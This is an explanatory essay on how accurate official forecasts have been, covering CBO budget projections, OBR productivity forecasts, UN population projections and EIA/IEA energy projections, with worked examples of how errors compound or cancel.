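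CBO's projections of the budget-year deficit had an average absolute error of 1.1 percent of GDP from 1985 to 2024. The error for 2023 was far larger. CBO had projected a deficit of $1.0 trillion, after adjusting for later laws, and the actual deficit was twice that. CBO had overestimated revenue by 11 percent and underestimated outlays by 9 percent, and in this case both errors made the projected deficit too small.

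### Why the deficit record looks wrong to the public

CBO overestimated the budget-year deficit about two-thirds of the time, even though federal debt has repeatedly exceeded its projections and surpluses it projected never came. The main reason for the difference is that CBO measures adjusted error, which excludes the effects of later laws, and those laws have often increased deficits.

The projection for 2021 is an extreme example. In March 2020, CBO projected outlays of $4.8 trillion for the following year. Congress then passed pandemic relief laws, and the government spent $6.8 trillion, so the published projection was 29 percent too low. CBO's adjustment added $2.2 trillion for the new laws, and the adjusted projection was about 3 percent too high.

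The pattern of errors probably contributes too. On average, CBO has overestimated the deficit by only 0.2 percent of GDP. Together with the other figures, this implies that its overestimates averaged about 1.0 percent of GDP and its underestimates about 1.4 percent. CBO has made particularly large errors near the start of recessions, mostly because it overestimated revenue. People are more likely to remember a year when the deficit suddenly doubles than several years when it is slightly smaller than projected.

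### Comparison with other forecasters

Budget projections depend on economic forecasts, which CBO compares with those of the administration and the Blue Chip consensus. The 2025 update of CBO's forecasting record also includes the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. The 2023 edition gives these results for forecasts of five-year averages, with the average error first and the root mean square error in brackets, both in percentage points:

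| Forecast | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real economic growth | 0.2 (1.1) | 0.5 (1.2) | 0.1 (1.0) |
| Unemployment rate | −0.1 (1.1) | −0.3 (1.2) | −0.2 (1.1) |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.2 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.8) |
| Three-month interest rate | 1.2 (1.6) | 0.8 (1.6) | 1.3 (1.7) |
| Ten-year interest rate | 0.9 (1.2) | 0.5 (1.3) | 1.0 (1.2) |

The administration was the most optimistic about growth and unemployment, and official forecasts in many countries show similar optimism. Its interest rate forecasts had the smallest bias because large overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, but they were no more accurate than the others. The differences between the three forecasters are small compared with the errors they share.

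The comparison is also slightly unfair to CBO. As CBO points out, the administration assumes that Congress will adopt the President's budget, and private forecasters make their own assumptions about policy. In early 2009 Blue Chip forecasters expected a stimulus law that CBO had to leave out of its forecast, and Congress passed one in February.

Forecasters may share errors because nobody could have foreseen the event, because they use similar data and methods, or because they herd, adjusting their forecasts towards each other's to avoid being wrong alone. For recessions, the evidence favours the first explanation. All three forecasters made much larger errors in forecasts published just before downturns, and some of those downturns followed events such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the pandemic. Even the current state of the economy is hard to measure at such times. When CBO prepared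 its January 2009 forecast, official data showed that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 0.5 percent in the third quarter of 2008, but the current estimate of that decline is 2.1 percent.

The interest-rate errors are harder to excuse in this way, because forecasters had decades to notice them. Still, the 34 five-year forecasts of the ten-year rate cover only about seven separate periods. If forecasts for each period were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of the seven would be too high about 6 percent of the time, so the record suggests a bias but does not prove one. Forecasters can also share a bias without copying one another, because economists who all estimate a normal interest rate from the same historical data will make the same mistake independently.

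Financial markets provide a partial check, since investors lose money when they are wrong. The OBR's 2026 evaluation found that British interest rates in 2024-25 were higher than market participants had expected in both March 2023 and March 2024. Investors can herd too, but their errors make it less likely that official forecasters were ignoring something obvious. A direct test of herding would need forecasts from individual members of the Blue Chip panel, rather than the totals that CBO publishes, to check whether members move towards the previous month's average when they have no new information.

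Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that they are right. The Blue Chip figure averages about 50 forecasts, which should remove most of the errors peculiar to one forecaster, yet it is about as accurate as CBO's single forecast. The 50 forecasters must therefore share most of the error that remains.

### Productivity and the OBR

Productivity forecasts have failed in a similar way to interest rate forecasts. Productivity is the amount produced per hour of work, and it largely determines how fast an economy can grow in the long run. CBO identifies three changes in the US trend. Productivity growth was 2.8 percent a year for 25 years, slowed to about 1.5 percent after 1973, rose to more than 3 percent in 1997 and fell to 1.4 percent from 2006. Forecasters expected the old trend to continue after each of the first two changes, so they projected too much growth after the first and too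 little after the second.

The OBR's productivity forecasts have mostly been too high. British productivity grew by about 2 percent a year before the 2008 financial crisis. From 2010 onwards, the OBR repeatedly forecast that growth would return to roughly that rate within a few years, but it averaged less than 1 percent over the following decade. Overestimating growth by one percentage point a year makes projected output about 5 percent too high after five years, and also inflates much of the projected tax revenue that depends on it. In November 2017 the OBR removed most of the expected recovery from its forecast, cutting projected productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year.

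The OBR's expectation of a recovery was defensible at first, because productivity had grown at a fairly steady rate for decades and earlier slowdowns after recessions had been temporary. But each year of weak growth was further evidence against a recovery, and the OBR was slow to change its forecast. CBO made a similar mistake when it was slow to recognise the slowdown in Medicare spending.

The OBR has since cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth again, by 0.3 percentage points to 1.0 percent, according to *OBR Releases Spring 2026 Economic Outlook* (2026). *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*, a news article on the OBR's November 2025 forecast, reports that the OBR raised its estimate of economic growth for 2025 from 1 percent to 1.5 percent but lowered its forecasts for the next four years because of weaker productivity.

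In October 2026, the OBR left its medium-term forecast for total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) unchanged and called the forecast "a highly uncertain judgement". It estimated that productivity growth 0.5 percentage points below forecast could raise annual borrowing by £40 billion, while growth 0.5 points above could reduce it by £50 billion. The government was on course to meet its main budget target for 2029-30 with £15 billion to spare. A productivity error half as large as those of the 2010s could therefore determine whether the government meets the target.

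The OBR's lower forecast should reduce the error if growth stays weak. But American forecasters had also adjusted to slow growth by 1997, just before productivity accelerated, and the OBR could now make the same mistake.

### The case against CBO

Critics argue that errors like these make CBO too unreliable to guide Congress. *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a report from the spending-transparency group Open the Books, concedes that CBO's routine forecasts have been "generally reliable" but argues that its estimates of major laws have been far off. The report also repeats the charge that these estimates favour Democratic policies.

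Its main example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance. In 2010, CBO estimated that the law's coverage provisions would cost $788 billion from 2010 to 2019. In 2012, it estimated $1.76 trillion for 2012 to 2022, which is 123 percent more. The most expensive provisions began in 2014, so the second estimate includes three more years of them, and the percentage is a poor measure of CBO's accuracy.

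The report's other figures on the same law show the opposite. In 2014 CBO projected that insurance subsidies would cost nearly $1 trillion over the following decade and the expansion of Medicaid $802 billion. The subsidies actually cost $694 billion and the expansion $873 billion. The combined projection was about 15 percent too high.

The 2009 stimulus law is weaker evidence of inaccurate projections than critics suggest, because CBO's estimate of its cost rose by about 7 percent, from an initial $787 billion to nearly $840 billion.

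The critics' strongest example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy. Open the Books reports that CBO expected the act to reduce deficits by $238 billion over ten years, and that by 2024 the estimate had become a $300 billion increase. The $538 billion change averages only about 0.2 percent of GDP a year, much less than CBO's usual error for the whole deficit. But lawmakers voting on a bill need to know whether it will raise or lower the deficit, and on these figures CBO got this wrong.

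The charge of partisan bias is unproven. All four laws that Open the Books examines passed under Democratic presidents, so they cannot show whether CBO treats Republican laws differently. Labonte's analysis of the 2001 tax cuts, which a Republican president signed, suggests that CBO underestimated the cost of those too.

The year-by-year errors that Open the Books lists also suggest that CBO's accuracy depends more on events than on the agency. For 2019, CBO overestimated revenue by 0.8 percent and underestimated outlays by 0.1 percent. For 2023, after the pandemic and the surge in inflation, the errors were 11 and 9 percent. Open the Books acknowledges that the administration's budget-year errors have been about the same size as CBO's.

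CBO overestimated spending in all sixteen eleventh-year projections in the record, which is a serious failure even if most of the errors share one cause. This is better evidence against CBO than most of its critics' examples, and it contradicts the common complaint that CBO understates the cost of government. Congress has good reason to use CBO's budget-year projections, since no rival's have been clearly more accurate, but it should not treat a projection of debt or interest costs ten years ahead as accurate to within a few percent.

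## The record of population projections

Population projections have often come within a few percent of the outcome over much longer periods than budget projections have. In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. According to the National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000), this was 3.6 percent too high, an error about half the size of CBO's average error for Medicare spending in the sixth year. The error was small partly because populations change slowly and partly because large errors within the projection happened to cancel out.

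### Demographic inertia

Population projections benefit from demographic inertia. Most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are alive now, so a forecaster can count them instead of predicting them. Conversable Economist's *Some Snapshots of the US Demographic Future* (2026) points out that every native-born American who will be 25 or older in 2050 is already alive. In 1998 the World Bank projected that about half of the people then alive would still be alive in 2050, when they would make up a third of the population. Budgets have far less inertia, because Congress can change spending sharply within a year, as it did in the pandemic.

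Inertia can also hide a change of direction. The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. In countries with low mortality, a generation replaces itself at a rate of about 2.1. A country that falls below that rate can still grow for decades if it has many young adults who could become parents. World fertility fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in 2015 to 2020, according to Buettner (2020) in *World Population Prospects*, but the world's population is still growing.

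### The cohort-component method

The standard way to project a population is the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The UN used simpler methods before 1963. From then until its 2022 edition, which moved to single years, it worked in five-year steps:

1. Estimate the current population of each country by sex and five-year age group.
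2. Apply an assumed death rate to each group, and move the survivors up to the next age group.
3. Multiply the number of women in each childbearing age group by an assumed birth rate, and put the surviving babies in the youngest group.
4. Add net migration (immigrants minus emigrants) to each group.
5. Repeat the calculation, using the result as the new starting population.

A simple example with 25-year steps shows how an error spreads. Suppose a country without migration has 30 people under 25, 35 people aged 25 to 49 and 35 people aged 50 to 74. Everyone survives to 75 and then dies. In each step, the middle group has 30 children for every 35 members. An analyst assumes 36 children, which is 20 percent too high.

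| | Under 25 | 25 to 49 | 50 to 74 | Total | Error in total (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 35 | 35 | 100 | |
| Actual, after 25 years | 30 | 30 | 35 | 95 | |
| Projected, after 25 years | 36 | 30 | 35 | 101 | +6 |
| Actual, after 50 years | 25.7 | 30 | 30 | 85.7 | |
| Projected, after 50 years | 30.9 | 36 | 30 | 96.9 | +13 |

After 25 years, the whole error is in the group under 25. After 50 years, the six extra children have become six extra adults, and the analyst has projected too many births again. In the third step, those extra adults have children, and projected births are 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), while the total population is 28 percent too high. Inertia only delays the effect of a wrong fertility assumption.

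### The world total

Bulatao reports in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* that 11 world forecasts made since 1957 missed the population of 2000 by 2.6 percent on average. All but one came within 4 percent. The exception was a UN forecast of 6.49 billion, which was about 410 million, or almost 7 percent, too high. The UN prepared it in 1968 but did not publish it until 1973, so some evaluators call it the 1968 forecast and others the 1973 forecast. The UN also made a separate, more accurate assessment in 1973.

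These errors look small as percentages of the total population because most of the total was never in doubt. In its 1968 assessment, the UN projected that the world would gain 3.2 billion people between 1965 and 2000. The actual gain was about 2.7 billion, so the UN overestimated growth by almost a fifth. The error in growth mattered more to anyone planning new schools or farmland.

The 11 forecasts are also not independent tests, since they are all for the same year. The UN's forecasts for 2000 were all too high, but its early projections for 1980 were too low. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares UN projections made since 1968 with later estimates for years up to 2020. Most of the projections were within 1 or 2 percent of those estimates.

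### Countries, age groups and migrants

Projections for single countries have been much less accurate. The National Research Council found that their average absolute error grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every five years of horizon, reaching 17 percent at 30 years. At 30 years, one projection in ten was more than 30 percent too high, and another one in ten was more than 20 percent too low.

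Small countries were the hardest to project. At a horizon of 20 years, the average error was 19 percent for countries with fewer than a million people, but 4 percent for those with at least 100 million. Forecasters pay less attention to small countries, and a modest number of migrants can greatly change their populations.

Some projection errors came from wrong estimates of the starting population. When Bhutan joined the UN in the early 1970s, it reported about 1 million inhabitants. The UN based its projections on that figure for over 30 years, until a 2005 census led it to cut its estimate for 1970 to 297,000. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, 35 million fewer than expected (Keilman, 1998, *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*). Demographers have since adjusted that count for people the census missed.

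As in the simple example, the projections were most accurate for people of working age. For major world regions, projections of the population aged 15 to 64 were usually within 2 percent of the actual figure. But 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America were on average 12 percent too high for children under five and 12 percent too low for people aged 80 and over, because the UN had expected too many births and too many deaths. Errors at the oldest ages matter most for pension programmes such as Social Security, which depend on mortality forecasts.

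Net migration was the hardest component to project. Forecasters got even its direction right in only 60 percent of cases, little better than chance. In most countries, migration is too small for these errors to matter much. Exceptions include oil states that suddenly attracted foreign workers, such as the United Arab Emirates, and countries that people fled during wars, such as Liberia. In a few such countries, net migration exceeded 5 percent of the population a year in some periods.

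### How errors cancel

Bulatao uses a formula that shows how errors in a single projection can offset each other:

ln(P\*/P) = ln(P₀\*/P₀) + (b\* − b)t − (d\* − d)t + (m\* − m)t

Here P₀ is the starting population and P is the population after *t* years. The letters *b*, *d* and *m* are the annual rates of births, deaths and net migration, and an asterisk marks a projected or assumed value. A forecaster who overestimates births and deaths by the same amount will still get the total right, because the two errors cancel.

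The UN's 1958 projection of the population in 1990 was accurate mainly because its errors in births and deaths offset each other. Keilman shows that its birth rates for 1950 to 1990 were too high by an average of 0.55 births a year per 100 people, and its death rates were too high by 0.70 deaths. By Bulatao's formula, the errors in births alone would have made the projected population of 1990 about 25 percent too high, and the errors in deaths alone would have made it about 24 percent too low.

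Errors in projected births and deaths offset each other partly by luck, but also because economic development tends to lower both birth and death rates, so a forecaster who underestimates development will overestimate both. Bulatao found that projections with too many births also had too little survival in 41 percent of cases, and that the reverse occurred in 20 percent. In a typical country projection, the errors in the separate components would add up to 13 percent if none cancelled, but 7 percent remains after cancellation.

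Errors also cancel between countries. In projections of 5 to 15 years, the average country error was seven or eight times the world error. China, India, Nigeria and the United States accounted for almost 40 percent of the absolute error in world projections. Forecasters usually projected too few people in China and too many in Nigeria. They also overestimated Mexico's population and underestimated that of the United States, partly because they expected too few Mexicans to emigrate. Migration errors do not affect the world total, because net migration for the world is zero.

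As a result, the accuracy of the world total is weak evidence of how well forecasters understood any particular country. Better data could even make the total less accurate. If the UN had corrected its figures for China but not Nigeria, it would have removed a negative error that was offsetting a positive one. Errors also don't cancel when the same surprise occurs in many countries at once. All the forecasts for 2000 were too high, largely because fertility fell faster than expected in several countries during the 1990s.

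### What demographers failed to foresee

In 1944 the American demographer Frank Notestein, who later became the first director of the UN Population Division, advised planners to assume that the world would have at least 3 billion people by 2000. It had 6 billion. Notestein's theory classed countries where birth rates had already fallen as being in "incipient decline", meaning that their populations would soon shrink. Instead, birth rates in many rich countries rose after the Second World War, during the baby boom. But the baby boom explains only a small part of his error, because most of the unexpected growth took place in poorer countries, where death rates fell quickly while birth rates stayed high.

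The UN then failed to foresee the end of the baby boom. In Northern America, total fertility fell from 3.3 in the early 1950s to 1.8 in the late 1970s. Fertility in Europe and Latin America also began to fall sharply in the 1960s. The UN's 1968 projection greatly overestimated future births in Europe, and its 1973 projection overestimated them by less. Researchers call this delay "assumption drag", in which forecasters treat the start of a new trend as a temporary fluctuation and keep the old assumption too long. The OBR's productivity forecasts followed the same pattern.

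Projections of mortality were also wrong. Life expectancy in the Soviet Union stopped rising around 1970, although every projection assumed it would keep rising. The UN first underestimated the effect of HIV/AIDS in southern Africa and then overestimated it. In 1992 it projected that life expectancy in Zimbabwe would be 57.3 years at the worst of the epidemic. In 2002 it lowered that figure to 33.1 years, but by 2019 its estimate was 43.7 years.

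### Recent revisions

The UN has lowered its long-range population projections in recent years. In 2019 it expected the world's population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. In 2022 it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. In 2024 it projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a decline to 10.2 billion in 2100. That final figure is 700 million, or 6 percent, lower than the UN had expected a decade earlier, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). One reason is that birth rates in some countries have fallen further than the UN anticipated.

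The UN contributed to this by assuming for many years that fertility in countries with low birth rates would eventually return to replacement level. Buettner notes that some demographers criticised this assumption. It led to the same kind of repeated error as the belief that interest rates would return to their historical average. The UN now uses a statistical model that allows fertility to settle at different levels below replacement, but its 2019 projections still had European fertility rising from 1.6 to 1.8 by the end of the century.

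Some researchers think the UN's figures are still much too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project that world population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that world fertility may have fallen to 2.2 or lower in 2026, a level the UN's 2019 edition projected only for 2045 to 2050. They also find that fertility is trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stability in any of them.

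The UN's repeated downward revisions make the direction of their argument plausible. The size of the gap is harder to judge because it depends on whether fertility will stop falling, and neither demographic theory nor the past record is a reliable guide to that. The theory of the demographic transition, in which countries move from high birth and death rates to low ones, helped forecasters predict that fertility would fall, but it doesn't show where fertility will settle. Demographers of the 1940s had also seen a long decline in rich countries and expected it to continue, but the baby boom followed.

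Projections for the United States have also been revised downward. CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that the population will grow from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056 and then begin to shrink. Its figure for 2055 is 2.1 percent, or about 8 million people, lower than the one CBO projected in January 2025. CBO reduced its fertility projections because of new data and a change in its method. It now expects the total fertility rate to fall from 1.58 in 2026 to 1.53 in 2036.

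CBO also lowered its projections of net immigration from 2025 to 2029, because of the administration's actions, a law passed in 2025 and revisions to past data. It estimates that net immigration was 410,000 in 2025, compared with an average of 1.1 million a year from 1990 to 2021. Immigration policy can therefore change a population projection much faster than births or deaths usually do. CBO's *An Update to the Demographic Outlook, 2025 to 2055*, published in September 2025, had already lowered the projected population for 2035 by 4.5 million from the January projection.

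CBO expects deaths to exceed births from 2030 onwards, while Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) puts the change in the mid-2030s. This is a large disagreement about an event only a few years away, but it does not imply very different populations, because when births and deaths are nearly equal, a small change in either can move the date by several years. Projected deficits are similarly sensitive because they are the difference between spending and revenue, which are both much larger.

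### Better data or better methods

The UN's population projections have become more accurate since the 1950s, but both its starting data and its methods improved over the same period. The evidence that better methods helped is strongest for the early decades. The UN's growth forecasts made in the late 1960s had errors about two-thirds as large as those made in the late 1950s. By then it had adopted the cohort-component method and begun to project countries separately. But the data were also improving, and China's 1953 census alone led the UN to add 100 million people to its estimate of the world's population.

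Later gains in accuracy are smaller than they appear. Projections of the year 2000 became steadily more accurate after 1970, but the National Research Council attributes this mostly to their shorter horizons. At a fixed horizon of ten years, the UN's average country error fell from 9.3 percent in the 1973 edition to 6.5 percent in 1980, but was 6.7 percent in 1984. The UN continued to refine its methods in the 1980s, which suggests that better methods were not the main cause of the earlier improvement.

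More direct evidence supports the importance of data. In its projections from the 1960s and 1970s, the UN underestimated the world's existing elderly population by up to 8 percent. Keilman found that this error had largely disappeared by the mid-1980s. He also reports that detailed studies of a few industrialised countries found only a weak link between more sophisticated methods and greater accuracy.

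How much of the remaining error comes from the starting data depends on what counts as starting data. The National Research Council attributes at least 60 percent of the bias in five-year projections to errors in the starting population, but only about 10 percent at 30 years. Bulatao also counts errors in the starting rates of fertility, mortality and migration. With those included, and without letting errors offset each other, the starting data account for about half of all error even at 30 years. Bulatao's measure is better for deciding what to fix, because getting today's birth rate wrong is a measurement error, not a failed prediction.

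However, better data would not have prevented the large errors in projected numbers of children and elderly people in Europe and Northern America, where the starting figures were already good. Data and methods are also hard to separate in countries with few records, because demographers need statistical methods even to estimate the current population. Better starting data are probably the main reason short-range projections have become more accurate, especially in poorer countries. For projections several decades ahead, the main difficulty is still predicting how many children people will have. The UN's newer statistical models, which also produce probabilistic projections, are too recent for anyone to know whether they predict this better.

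## The record of energy projections

Like a population, a country's total energy use usually changes slowly, because cars, furnaces and factories last for years. The mix of energy sources can change much faster if one technology becomes cheap. Agencies have projected many of the totals fairly well, but they failed to foresee how quickly shale gas would grow in the United States and solar power almost everywhere.

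### Totals and their parts

O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, examined EIA's projections from 1982 to 2000. Projections of total energy use 10 to 13 years ahead had an average error of about 4 percent, but only because two larger errors offset each other. Energy use equals GDP multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. At horizons of ten years or more, EIA's projections were over 15 percent too high for GDP and over 15 percent too low for intensity. With errors of exactly 15 percent, the projected total would be 1.15 × 0.85, or about 98 percent of the actual figure.

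Those early projections of total energy use tended to be too low. Later ones were usually too high, so an agency that had corrected for the early bias would have made its errors worse. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) gives these results for its baselines. The first two rows cover vintages from 1994 onwards and the others cover vintages from 2007 onwards:

| Quantity | Average absolute error (percent) | Projections that were too high (percent) |
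|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.2 | 81.3 |
| Electricity sales | 7.4 | 70.5 |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9 | 63.2 |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8 | 8.1 |
| Wind generation | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| Solar generation | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8 | 97.8 |

The errors for individual sources are linked. Total generation in the model has to match demand, so too much coal power means too little of something else. The percentages also don't show how much the errors differ in absolute size. The average solar error was 38 billion kilowatt-hours a year, while the average coal error was 513 billion, over 13 times as much. Critics of EIA usually cite solar, but planners deciding how many coal mines or railway wagons the country would need had more reason to criticize its projections.

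The IEA's world projections show the same pattern. *Historical Variation of IEA Energy and CO2 Emission Projections* (Fazendeiro and Simões, 2021) averaged the projections for 2010 from six outlooks published between 1994 and 2004. On average, the outlooks projected that world energy use would grow by 35 percent from 1994 to 2010. It grew by 43 percent, so the projected total was about 6 percent too low. They projected 62 percent growth for China, where energy use grew by 161 percent. They projected slightly too much growth for the mostly rich countries of the OECD, which offset a little of the error for China.

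Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland examined every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022. They report in pv magazine that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it greatly underestimated the growth of renewable electricity, especially solar. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) uses their data to show that the IEA also went wrong on coal. Its outlooks from 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in coal-fired generation, but by 2010 the agency had cut that projection substantially.

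### Shale gas

EIA's 2026 retrospective attributes many of the errors in the agency's U.S. projections to shale gas. From about 2008, drilling companies used longer horizontal wells and better hydraulic fracturing, which breaks the rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract far more gas at lower cost. Gas production grew faster than in nearly all of EIA's projected cases. In some years it exceeded even the side case for high oil and gas supply, which assumed larger resources and faster technical progress.

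Cheap gas then displaced coal in power stations, and coal use fell faster than the baseline and most side cases projected. Environmental regulations closed more coal plants in the 2020s. The side cases with high economic growth were often less accurate than the baseline, because they assumed a larger economy would burn more coal.

The same drilling methods also raised oil production. In every baseline from the 1998 to the 2018 edition, the United States remained a net importer of petroleum through 2020, but it actually became a net exporter in late 2019. A single unexpected improvement in drilling accounts for much of EIA's errors for gas, coal, oil and trade, so those errors are not independent.

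Despite this upheaval, electricity prices stayed close to the projections or slightly below them, because cheaper gas and renewable power offset higher spending on equipment and regulation. Total energy use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s, although successive baselines projected growth. Assuming no change would probably have been more accurate than most of those baselines, though demand from AI data centres may make that assumption less reliable for electricity.

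A side case is useful only to the extent that it covers a wide enough range of assumptions. EIA's high-supply case was wide enough for oil in most years but too narrow for gas in some years. Its side case for renewables was much too narrow. According to Boston University's *Signs of Hope?*, American wind capacity in 2020 was 16 times the level in EIA's baseline from 2000 and four times that in its "high renewables" case.

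### The IEA's solar projections

In 2010 the IEA projected that the world would have 294 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that level by 2016, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. By the end of 2025 it had about 2,800 GW, as reported in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

The IEA updated its starting point every year but kept projecting little or no further growth in annual solar additions. The world added 97 GW in 2017, and the main scenario of the IEA's 2018 outlook then showed annual additions declining steadily to 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). That article includes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that plots each outlook against the outcome. In 2025 the world added 605 GW, according to IEA figures in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new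 PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

Even the IEA's most ambitious scenario underestimated the growth of solar power. In the net zero emissions scenario of its 2022 outlook, annual solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. Additions in 2025 had already reached 92 percent of that level.

Other forecasters also underestimated solar. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) found that even Greenpeace, an environmental group with good reason to favour solar, projected too little of it. BloombergNEF, a commercial research firm, forecast in 2019 that the world would add 124 to 157 GW of solar in 2021, and later raised the range to 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. A bias towards fossil fuels is therefore probably not the only reason for the IEA's low projections.

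EIA's solar projections have sometimes been too high. The Breakthrough Institute found that EIA's first outlook, from 1979, projected that solar would supply 1.5 percent of American electricity in 2020, and the country was close to that level by 2017. The 1990 outlook projected nearly 0.7 percent by 2010, about ten times the actual share of 0.07 percent. In 2010 EIA projected only 0.03 percent by 2035, less than half the share solar already had. The 1979 projection, made 41 years ahead, was by far the most accurate of the three, probably by luck.

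### Flat additions and exponential growth

Errors in the assumed growth rate of a young technology compound into much larger errors in projected capacity. Creutzig reports that the IEA assumed annual growth in solar capacity of 16 to 32 percent between 1998 and 2010, while actual growth averaged 38 percent. After ten years, capacity is 5.7 times as large if it grows at 19 percent a year and 25 times as large if it grows at 38 percent.

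If companies install *a* gigawatts this year and annual additions grow at a rate *g*, the total they add over the next *n* years is:

total = a × (1 + g) × [(1 + g)ⁿ − 1] / g

Suppose capacity additions are 10 GW a year. If they stay flat, the total over the next ten years is 100 GW. If they grow by 30 percent a year, it is 10 × 1.3 × (1.3¹⁰ − 1) / 0.3, or about 554 GW. In the first year, annual additions in the two cases differ by only 3 GW, which an analyst could easily dismiss as a temporary fluctuation. In the tenth year, they differ by 128 GW.

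Growth of this kind can sustain itself because solar panels become cheaper as companies make more of them. The experience curve describes this relationship: cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If that share is *L*, then:

cost = starting cost × (1 − L)ᵈ

Here *d* is the number of doublings of cumulative output, log₂(new cumulative output / old cumulative output). Creutzig puts the fall for solar modules at about 23 percent per doubling. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* gives a range of 20 to 25 percent.

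To apply the curve to the example, suppose companies had already installed 43 GW, about what steady growth of 30 percent would have produced by then:

| After ten years | Flat additions | Additions growing by 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual additions (GW) | 10 | 138 |
| Cumulative capacity (GW) | 143 | 597 |
| Doublings since the start | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Fall in cost (percent) | 36 | 63 |

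Even if companies installed about 100 GW every year for two decades, with no growth, panels would become more than a third cheaper. Koomey argues that this makes the IEA's projections inconsistent, because it is hard to see why buyers would not want more panels at the lower price. The experience curve describes how output affects cost, not how cost affects demand, so it does not prove that they would buy more. But a projection with falling costs and flat sales is consistent only if something else holds sales back.

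### The case for flat additions

The IEA named several such forces in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, which it published soon after the 2018 outlook. Solar additions had grown by 27 percent a year over the previous five years. At that rate, they would exceed 2,100 GW a year in 2030, over six times the capacity of all the power stations built worldwide in 2015. The combined policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW of new solar a year.

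The IEA also argued that solar power becomes less valuable as its share grows, because all the panels in a region produce most of their electricity around midday. It expected new solar plants in India to be cheaper than coal plants by 2025 but to become less competitive after 2030, once this effect was included. It pointed to onshore wind, where annual additions fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even though costs were falling. It warned that the solar market "may stagnate or decline" without stronger policies.

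Growth of 27 percent a year from 97 GW, the naive rule that the IEA rejected, would have given 656 GW in 2025, which is 8 percent above the actual 605 GW. Flat additions of 97 GW a year, the pattern the IEA defended, would have been 84 percent too low, an error about ten times as large. The IEA's arguments were still reasonable, and the one from wind was based on a real case.

That result does not justify trusting exponential growth in general. The Breakthrough Institute warned against extrapolating solar's exponential growth decades ahead, and noted that solar was showing signs of stalling in Italy, Greece, Germany and Spain. Global growth continued anyway, partly because other countries began installing panels on a large scale. For total American energy use, assuming no change worked better over much the same period. An analyst has to decide in advance which rule suits the quantity, and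 the experience curve can help. A mass-produced device with rapidly falling costs and a small market share is more likely to keep growing exponentially than a mature total such as national energy use.

### Separating the causes

EIA's baseline, like CBO's, assumes current law, so it let American tax credits for wind and solar expire on schedule. Congress extended the credits several times, and successive baselines were too low for wind and solar as a result. EIA acknowledges that this follows from the baseline's design. State laws requiring utilities to buy renewable power added to the error.

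However, assuming that credits always survive would also have failed. In 2025, after the US government began phasing out the credits early, the IEA cut its forecast for US solar capacity additions through 2030 by almost 40 percent, or about 140 GW, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*. A side case with the credits extended, published beside the baseline, would have served users better in both periods.

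Expiring policies explain much less of the IEA's error. Its main scenario in those years assumed that governments would renew existing policies. Koomey compared that scenario with one in which the policies lapsed, and found that renewal nearly doubled projected annual solar installations for 2040 in the 2017 outlook and raised them by about half in the 2018 outlook. A scenario with much stronger climate policy roughly doubled them again. By 2025, actual annual additions were already about six times the 2017 level.

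Pielke's reading of the LUT data supports the same conclusion. Actual solar additions far exceeded even the IEA's normative scenarios, which are built to meet climate goals. Those scenarios also overestimated nuclear power. If weak policy assumptions were the main problem, the scenarios with strong policies would have included enough solar.

The more likely cause is the way the models handled cost. The Breakthrough Institute says that the IEA failed to account for falling costs. Creutzig found that energy models in general represented the experience curve poorly and underestimated the costs of competing technologies, which made solar look less attractive. The EIA also failed to foresee how quickly solar cells would become cheaper.

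Some models also contained explicit limits on growth. Koomey and his colleagues tested how the 1999 version of EIA's model treated wind, and he recalls finding three levels of constraints that blocked wind power even when they added high carbon taxes. He suspects the IEA's model has similar limits but does not show that it does. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer suggest that the IEA's model includes only large batteries owned by utilities. Leaving out batteries in homes and cars would make a grid with a lot of solar look harder to run.

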